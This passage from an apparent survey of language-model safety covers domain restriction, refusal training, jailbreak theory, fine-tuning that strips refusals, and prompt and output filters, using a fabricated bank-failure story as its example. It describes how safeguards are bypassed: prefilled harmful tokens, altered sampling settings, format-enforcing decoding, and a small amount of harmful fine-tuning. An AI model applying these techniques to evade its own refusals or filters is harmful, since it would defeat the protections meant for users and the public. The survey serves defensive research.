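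The distortion is greatest when the permitted tokens had little probability. A model about to answer in ordinary prose is very unlikely to start with an opening brace, so forcing one leads it to produce text it would rarely have written. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that these distortions add up over a reply. A developer who tested a model in free conversation can't assume that it will behave the same way when its output must follow a schema. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that attackers can also use format-enforcing software to bypass a model's refusals.

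### Restricting a model to one subject

A developer who wants a chatbot to write freely, but only about medicine or tax, can't list the permitted replies or describe them in a grammar. The developer usually instructs the model to stay on the subject instead, but this works poorly. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models specific jobs in several languages and tested whether they declined requests outside those jobs. Even the strongest models were far from reliable, though adding reminders to the prompt helped substantially.

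*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a restriction with a mathematical guarantee. VALID combines two models. The main model, *L*, is a capable general model that reads the prompt *x* and proposes a reply *y*. The guide model, *G*, is much smaller, and its developers train it only on text about the permitted subject. *G* never receives the prompt and only estimates how likely the proposed reply is as text on that subject.

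VALID returns the reply if the main model doesn't consider it too much more likely than the guide does:

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the reply and *k* is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the reply fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then the system abstains. Writing *M* for the whole system, the guarantee is

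$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

In a single try, the main model proposes *y* with probability *L(y|x)*, and the system returns it only if it passes the test, which requires *L(y|x)* to be no more than 2<sup>*kN*</sup>*G(y)*. The chance of getting *y* in one try therefore can't exceed 2<sup>*kN*</sup>*G(y)*, and the chance over *T* tries is at most *T* times that bound. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented.

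Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a main model that gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on the subject and 0.01 if it isn't. With *k* set to 2, the main model's probability may be up to four times the guide's per token. The on-subject reply passes because its ratio is 2, and the off-subject reply fails because its ratio is 10. The chance that the system gives a particular off-subject reply of ten tokens in a single try is at most 2<sup>20</sup> × 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 100 trillion. A jailbreak that makes the main model certain to write those ten tokens increases the ratio, so the system rejects the reply every time.

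In the medical experiment, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The team trained the guide on roughly 200,000 medical questions and answers and used questions about other topics as the forbidden material. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of medical texts. For 95 percent of the off-subject texts, the chance of producing that exact text was provably below one in 10 billion, whatever the prompt. The results were similar for Shakespeare's plays and computer science news.

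Stricter guarantees make the system reject more correct answers. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the main model alone scored 73.4 percent. The score fell to 66.7 percent when the team required a limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> for every forbidden text in their sample, and to 47.7 percent at 10<sup>−10</sup>. An answer counted only if the main model got it right and the system accepted it. A developer could avoid these rejections by using the guide alone, but the guide answers questions much worse than the combined system.

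The limit applies to each forbidden text separately, not to all of them together. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10<sup>−9</sup> for a service that handles ten requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one off-subject reply a year. That calculation covers only one particular text. A story with 40 places where either of two synonyms would do has about a trillion wordings. Limits of 10<sup>−9</sup> on each add up to about 1,000, and a limit on a probability guarantees nothing if it is above one. The total may still be tiny in practice, because the limit usually shrinks as a text gets longer. In the example above, it shrinks by a factor of 25 with each extra token, so the total would stay small if the number of forbidden wordings grew by a smaller factor per token. But nobody can list all the forbidden texts, so Emde and colleagues check a sample.

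The bigger gap is that the safeguard can miss harmful output within the permitted subject. The guide has no access to the prompt, so it can accept a reply that only makes sense as an answer to a different question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. They add that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot with this safeguard would almost certainly not return the bank story, but it might return false medical advice. The protection is weakest on services where a fake article would resemble the usual content. On a financial news service, for example, a guide trained on reports of bank failures would probably assign the false story a fairly high probability and let it through.

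### Bounds for a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to one particular prompt. The simplest way to estimate this is to sample replies and count the harmful ones. If none of 100 replies is harmful, a standard statistical formula puts the true rate below 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to about four in a million takes a million replies, all harmless. Sampling also can't prove that the rate is above zero until a harmful reply turns up.

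Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies instead of waiting for them to appear. They treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and use the model's internal activity to choose which branches to explore. Whenever the search finds a harmful reply, they add its exact probability to a running total. The true rate of harmful replies is at least this total, because the total leaves out only those the search hasn't reached. If the search misses many of them, the total is less informative but still a valid lower bound.

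Four experiments tested small open-weight models with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, enough to sample about 11 to 95 replies. None of the sampled replies was harmful, which gave upper limits of between 3.8 and 28.4 percent on the probability of a harmful reply. The search proved lower limits that were mostly above zero but never higher than about 1.3 in a million, leaving a very wide range for the true probability. In three of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so these limits are a poor measure of real danger.

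The results also can't certify that a model is safe. The bounds from Nazeri and colleagues cover every harmful text, but only for one prompt at a time, which the researcher picks. VALID's guarantee holds for any prompt but covers only one text at a time. Someone trying to misuse a model can vary both the prompt and the text, and no method here gives a useful limit for that case.

### What the restrictions cost

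Even restrictions that seem trivial can make a model less useful. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models to answer 40 questions while following a simple rule, such as avoiding commas or the word "the". They stated each rule in the prompt and did not enforce it during decoding. Judges compared the answers with unrestricted ones and rated them 14 to 48 percent less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge. In a closer check of three models, the restricted answers kept half the original factual claims. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, confirmed the loss.

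Rules a company might really use had similar effects. The team tested four such rules on two small models: a professional tone, no opening pleasantries, cautious legal wording and plain language. Comprehensiveness fell by an average of 22 percent for the Llama model and 34 percent for the Qwen model. Banning opening pleasantries alone reduced the Qwen model's comprehensiveness by 40 percent.

The models could still write full answers under these rules. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit, they kept 59 to 96 percent of the original length, compared with 13 to 52 percent when they answered in a single step. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's thoroughness to a few habitual ways of writing.

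For formats such as JSON, the evidence is more mixed. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. Among the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it during decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the loss.

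The scores of three of the four commercial models barely fell, and some improved, when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. Enforcing the format had less predictable effects. GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on mathematics with enforced JSON, but its accuracy fell by 59 points with enforced XML. Other researchers doubt that formats do much harm. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites an analysis that found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios and suggested that other differences between the tests may explain earlier results.

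A developer who tests only the restricted version of a chatbot can easily miss these drawbacks. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a judge score each of one model's answers separately, the restrictions seemed to lower quality by only 3.5 percent. When the same judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the loss was 23 percent.

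## Fine-tuning a model to refuse, and fine-tuning that undoes it

A general-purpose chatbot has to write freely about almost anything, so its developer can't confine it to a fixed list of outputs, a grammar or a single subject. Developers mostly rely on refusal training, which makes some outputs less likely without ruling any out. How well this stops targeted misuse depends on how unlikely those outputs become and how easily a user can make them likely again.

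### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually follows the three stages that produced InstructGPT. The developer starts with demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good reply. For the bank story, a good reply might be to decline and offer to explain how bank failures work. Training raises the probability of each token of that reply, given the request and the tokens before it. The demonstrations must also include harmless requests with full answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

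The developer then collects preference pairs. Each pair contains two replies to the same request, such as the refusal and the fake article, with a label for the better one. These labels can train a reward model, as they did for InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, extends the training to requests for which nobody wrote a reply. But the model learns only from replies it produces, and once it refuses a request nearly every time, it produces almost no harmful replies for the reward model to penalise.

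OpenAI changed the first stage for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company gave a model each request together with the relevant safety policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. Another model discarded the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the policy from the requests and trained on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to apply the policy without being shown it.

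### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training of this kind teaches a model to decide which requests to answer and which to decline. Yuan and colleagues show how much that decision depends on wording. They asked o3 in two different ways for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

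Their alternative, safe completions, judges the reply instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. During reinforcement learning, one score, *s*, measures how well the reply follows the safety policy, and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

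$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview without the dangerous details might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the overview.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. It compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, using another model to judge the replies. GPT-5 replied safely more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On a separate set of 620 biology requests, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

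GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so a controlled experiment is a fairer test of safe completions. The team trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers rated 87 percent of the refusal model's replies safe and 90 percent of the safe-completion model's, and they more often found the safe-completion model's replies helpful. But the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. The clearest benefit of safe completions was more helpful replies at about the same level of safety.

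The requests came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so these results provide little evidence about someone who searches for a weak point. The requests covered illegal activity, sexual content, hate and private information, but not fabricated news. In JailNewsBench, GPT-5's refusals of requests for fabricated news still depended heavily on wording, and it refused far more often when the requests carried the label "fake news".

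Safe completions may not work well for fake news. A model can explain how explosives work without giving quantities, but a false report that a named bank has failed is harmful at any level of detail. The model could invent a bank or mark the article as fiction, but the user could change the name or delete the label in seconds.

Other researchers have tried to improve the content of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make a model explain its refusals and offer alternatives, without changing which requests it declines.

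### How training changes probabilities

Reinforcement learning can damage a model's other abilities if it changes the model too much. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. If *β* sets the strength of the penalty, the new probabilities *q* should maximise

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

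where *p* is the old probability of reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward. The solution is known as exponential tilting:

$$q(y \mid x)\propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller *β* lets the reward change the model more. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution, but it never computes the reward separately.

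Suppose the original model would answer a certain prompt with the bank story 1 percent of the time. The story gets a reward of −10, every other reply gets 0, and *β* is 1. The exponential of −10 is about 0.000045, so the story's probability falls to about 1 in 2.2 million. The story stays in the model's support because its probability is still above zero.

The result depends heavily on the original probability, which the user can change with the prompt:

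| Original probability of the story | *β* = 2 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 48 billion |
| 50 percent | 1 in 150 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| 99 percent | 40 percent | 1 in 220 | 1 in 4.9 million |

With *β* at 1, a prompt that would have made the original model almost certain to write the story raises the trained model's probability of writing it to about 1 in 220. This assumes the reward stays at −10 for every prompt. On an unusual prompt, the reward model might not score the story as harmful, and the training would then do nothing to suppress it. Real training also only approximates the ideal solution.

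If training has made the story's first token very unlikely, top-k or nucleus sampling will usually stop the model from producing the story at all, but only for that prompt and those settings. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that varying the sampling settings got Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model, to give harmful answers to 54.9 percent of the requests in one test. The model refused almost all of the same requests under normal settings. A company that hosts a model can lock these settings, but anyone who downloads one can choose their own.

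### Behavior Expectation Bounds

If the story still has some probability, a user might be able to raise that probability with the right prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists, and they calculate how long it needs to be. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds.

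It starts from the observation that a model learns from many kinds of text, some polite and some abusive, some honest and some deceptive. Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, *P*<sub>−</sub>, and a well-behaved one, *P*<sub>+</sub>:

$$P=\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight *α* is the bad component's share before the model receives any prompt. Refusal training can make it extremely small. A prompt then changes the weights, because text that is more typical of the bad component is evidence for that component. The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

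$$\frac{\text{new weight of } P_-}{\text{new weight of } P_+}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(\text{prompt})}{P_+(\text{prompt})}$$

Suppose the odds of the bad component start at 1 to 1,000,000, and the user adds pieces of context that are each ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Each piece multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after six pieces. After eight they are 100 to 1, and the model behaves almost exactly like its bad component.

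To turn this into a theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make two assumptions about the bad component. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number *γ* whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the good component, so that each further sentence drawn from it adds, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence *d*, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For any small margin *ε*, there is then a prompt of

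$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*.

This result is worrying for developers because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/*α*. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/*α*) is between 18 and 30 and that *d* is between 5 and 20. If ln(1/*α*) is 30, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. With a margin of 0.1, the formula still gives prompts of only about one to seven sentences. Making the bad component another million times less likely adds fewer than three sentences, even at the lowest estimate of *d*.

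Other precautions lengthen the prompt the user needs but don't change the conclusion. If a company puts its own instructions about good behaviour before the user's text, the length the user needs grows only in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates 100 replies and returns the best-behaved one, the user needs less than one extra sentence when *d* is 5. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them.

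Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used that copy's text as the prompt for the original. The original became disagreeable within a few sentences, and the standard safety instructions delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated *d* to be five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

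The theorem doesn't show how hard these prompts are to find. Its proof builds one by sampling from the bad component, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge is inaccessible in practice. Their experiment needed a fine-tuned copy of the model, which someone using a hosted chatbot doesn't have, although text from another badly behaved model might work instead.

The theorem also assumes that the model's distribution is a mixture with one component that behaves badly after every possible prompt. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, but it may not contain such a component. A model might write propaganda in many contexts and still refuse in others. The theorem also concerns the average behaviour of the next sentence, whereas targeted misuse needs a complete article about one particular bank. And it covers only the model, without a separate filter that could block the prompt or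 the reply. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that making harmful behaviour rare is enough to protect a model from people who choose their prompts.

### Why refusals fail in practice

*Jailbroken* (2023) traces successful jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that the model follows instructions at the expense of safety. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a much wider range of text than its safety training includes, so it can understand a request in a form that the safety training did not cover.

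GPT-4o complied with requests for false articles more often in Urdu than in English, which may be an example of the second cause. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a test that also fits this cause. The test supports the idea that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination lies outside what the safety training covered.

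Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness in the models of 2023 and 2024. Refusal often depended on the first few tokens of the reply. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the original versions, which had no safety training. The probabilities that the two versions assigned to harmful answers differed mostly in the opening tokens. More than 96 percent of the chat models' replies to harmful requests began with one of a few stock phrases.

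Most of the reduction in harmful answers came from the phrases that open a refusal. The base Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the test requests. When Qi and colleagues made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent, because text that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore score well on such tests by teaching a model little more than how to begin its response.

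The probability of the bank story is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make the whole story very unlikely by suppressing only the first token. If the model gets past that token, it writes the rest as readily as before. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57 percent of the time.

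Normal training gives a model few examples of starting a harmful answer and then refusing. People who write demonstrations don't include them, and a model that reliably opens with an apology rarely produces a harmful opening during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 256 examples that began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer then succeeded only 2.8 to 4.5 percent of the time, and the model was only slightly less useful on ordinary requests. Automatically optimised jailbreaks still worked 18.4 percent of the time on the main test, down from 36.5 percent.

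Researchers have since tried to extend this protection through the whole reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserts it again partway through an answer. This produces internal activity that clearly separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly as the answer gets longer. The text the model has just written carries a much weaker signal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of a model's training examples. This suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation, on average across three models.

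These methods should help most when an answer becomes more obviously harmful as it continues, as instructions for a weapon do. A fake news article may contain far fewer signs of harm for a model to react to, since it can read like a true one throughout.

### The "harm floor" experiment

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (July 2026), Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay tried to measure how much harmful output remains after safety training and simple filtering. They call training support-preserving if every output that was possible before is still possible afterwards. Exponential tilting has this property as long as nothing sets a probability to exactly zero. Their first theorem follows almost directly from the definition, because if training multiplies a harmful output's positive probability by a positive number, the result is still positive.

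For the experiment, they gave models adversarial prompts, mostly about cybersecurity and general safety, and let a filter make a limited number of requests to the model before choosing a reply. One type of filter simply picked the candidate with the lowest risk score. With that filter, the share of replies that counted as harmful was:

| Model | 1 request | 16 requests | 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
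| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42 percent | 28 percent | 26 percent |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24 percent | 12 percent | 9 percent |

Other filters gave similar results. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rate levels off above zero, and they call the remainder a harm floor.

The main weakness is how Dutt and colleagues measured harm. A program labelled replies by looking for signs such as step-by-step instructions, hacking terms, and phrases typical of refusals. A sound explanation of how to protect a website could easily contain the first two. If the program wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model would appear to have a harm floor of 9 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they used this method instead of human judgment, and that their figures aren't definitive lower bounds.

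The experiment also measured something different from what the theorem describes. If the largest model had a 24 percent chance of a harmful reply on every prompt, and the filter always recognised a safe one, all 16 candidates would be harmful only about once in eight billion prompts. The measured rate of 12 percent must have another cause. Perhaps some prompts nearly always produced replies that the program flagged, or perhaps the filter's risk score missed what the program counted. Neither has much to do with the tiny probabilities that survive training. The largest model's rate was still falling, by a quarter between 16 and 64 requests, so it's unclear from the data where it would stop.

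### How further training removes refusals

A user who can train a model further can undo its refusals without a clever prompt, because the same process that taught it to refuse can teach it to comply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates to its weights, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The first few tokens of its replies changed most, which helps explain why so little training was enough.

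Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken refusals. After fine-tuning on a set of conversation summaries, the same model gave harmful answers 23.4 percent of the time. A company that adapts a model for its own work may therefore undo part of the model's safety training without intending to.

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit the damage. Qi and colleagues designed a training method that strongly resists changes to the first five tokens of a reply. With this method, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under standard fine-tuning, and the model learned ordinary tasks almost as well. But the method works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it, and someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use standard fine-tuning instead.

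Researchers have therefore tried to build resistance into the weights before release. One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, links harmful and harmless abilities so that training on harmful answers makes the whole model worse.

Independent tests of such defences have been discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against it. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

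Hossain and colleagues searched through many settings for each attack, which a defence's inventors may have little incentive to do. A review they cite found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and SEAM could fail even without further training, and argue that safeguards will stay vulnerable as long as they suppress harmful knowledge instead of removing it.

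### Removing the knowledge instead

A model can't output information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch on data with certain biology texts removed. They chose subjects related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, so they could measure the effect safely.

Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90 percent of the total. A small classifier then screened the rest for documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 percent of those in the main training stage.

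The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and far worse on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text, and they still did worse on it than the unfiltered model. Earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left the filtered models just as ignorant of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which disrupts a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

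O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone who already has the equipment. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests cost their creators more than $200,000. Their evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, some of which a model can answer by spotting patterns. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right on the original test, so they removed many of the questions that models could guess.

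The larger limitation is that a model that lacks information can still use it when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that people would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the result would be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost nothing but kept its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, imagining an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget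 of over a million dollars.

On four internal biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one and lower on the other three. On a set of outside biology tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk in either field. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the release added little to what open-weight models could already do. They hadn't given those models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

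OpenAI had also cut some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training by about half. This had no substantial effect. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter tried to remove every relevant document. A fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about 500 after a developer discards half the data, and that is enough for a large model to learn it.

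The worst-case test is useful because it doesn't assume that safeguards will last. But its result applies to one model at one time. Frontier open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, as Hossain and colleagues note, so a comparison with o3 is little help in judging the open-weight models of late 2026. Developers would have to repeat the test for each release, and no one can recall a model from people who have already downloaded it.

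### Whether any of this could work for fake news

Filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* because the biology questions required precise facts from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works for general tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic material from training data sometimes made models easier to misuse, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

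Writing fake news depends even less on rare knowledge. A model learns to write news reports from honest journalism, and it needs the same skill to summarise an article, draft a press release or help a reporter. Removing every known fake from its training data would leave that skill intact. The user supplies the false part, such as the name of the bank and the claim that it has failed. The filtered biology models also did well when the prompt contained the information they were missing.

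Tamper-resistant training has a related problem. SEAM is designed so that updates improving harmful answers make harmless ones worse. This may be possible when the two kinds of text differ a lot. But a false report of a bank failure can be nearly identical to a true one, so the updates that improve them should be nearly identical too. If training on the false report damaged the model, training on the true one would probably damage it as well.

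Refusal training does block some requests for fake news on a hosted model. But the open-weight models in JailNewsBench complied with most plain requests before anyone had altered their weights, so removing their safeguards could help a propagandist with at most the remaining third or so of those requests.

A worst-case test for fake news would also differ from OpenAI's biology tests, which tested whether extra training could take a model past a dangerous level of ability that it hadn't yet reached. Open-weight models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters already write usable fake articles, and copies of them will remain available whatever the next developer does. If a new release is judged by how much it adds to existing models, as gpt-oss was, a model that writes better fake news will nearly always pass.

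## Filters on prompts and outputs

A company that hosts its own model can filter prompts and outputs in addition to relying on the model's training, and users can't remove or retrain the filter. But a filter meant to stop the bank story also screens everyone else's requests, and it can only be so strict because nearly all of those are harmless.

### From a written policy to a decision

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its filters. Anthropic starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the constitution forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the filter tends to block too much.

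Language models write most of the filter's training examples. A model that has not been trained to refuse generates requests on each subject in the policy, then answers them. Another model discards any refusals. The team expands the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and applying known jailbreaks to them, and uses a model to invent more attacks. It also adds harmless material from contractors. Finally, it fine-tunes a language model on all these examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful.

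The developer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any prompt or output that scores above it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their prompt and output filters. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives, which are permitted requests or outputs that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

The decision can come at three points. A check before generation saves the cost of writing a reply, but it has only the prompt to go on. A check after generation has the whole text, but the user has to wait for it. Chatbots usually display their replies as they write them, so Anthropic's output filter works during generation. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the reply as soon as that estimate passes the threshold *τ*. It therefore blocks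 a reply whenever

$$\max_t \, p_t > \tau$$

One high score anywhere in a reply is enough to trigger the filter, so a long harmless reply is more likely to cause a false alarm than a short one. The user may also read the beginning of a harmful reply before the filter stops it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter reacted. If the bank story takes 600 tokens, 128 tokens is about a fifth of it, enough for the headline and opening paragraph.

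### Keyword lists, classifiers, judges and probes

A keyword list is the simplest filter. It costs almost nothing to run and anyone can see why it blocked a text, but it matches words regardless of context. A list that blocks "bank" near "collapse" would stop a history essay about 1929 but miss a story about a lender that "closed its doors".

A small classifier learns from examples instead, so it can recognise a forbidden subject in new wording, but it is weak on anything the examples left out. Sharma and colleagues caught more jailbreaks as they increased the size of their classifiers, the amount of training data and the variety of rewording in it.

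A developer can also give the policy to a general language model and ask it to judge each exchange. This needs no training, and the developer can change the policy by editing a paragraph. However, a capable judge is expensive to run on every message. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three versions of such a judge, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuned classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less.

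Probes need even less computation because they reuse calculations the main model has already made. A linear probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal activity by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

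Training a probe to judge a reply in progress is awkward, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Many harmful replies begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those beginnings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off, and then weight the training error at each token by

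$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau_w)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau_w)}$$

where *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score and *τ<sub>w</sub>* sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless beginning of a harmful reply then counts for almost nothing, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply counts heavily.

In a test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, a probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents another company's model usually can't add one.

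### The base-rate problem

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in eleven blocked requests would be harmful.
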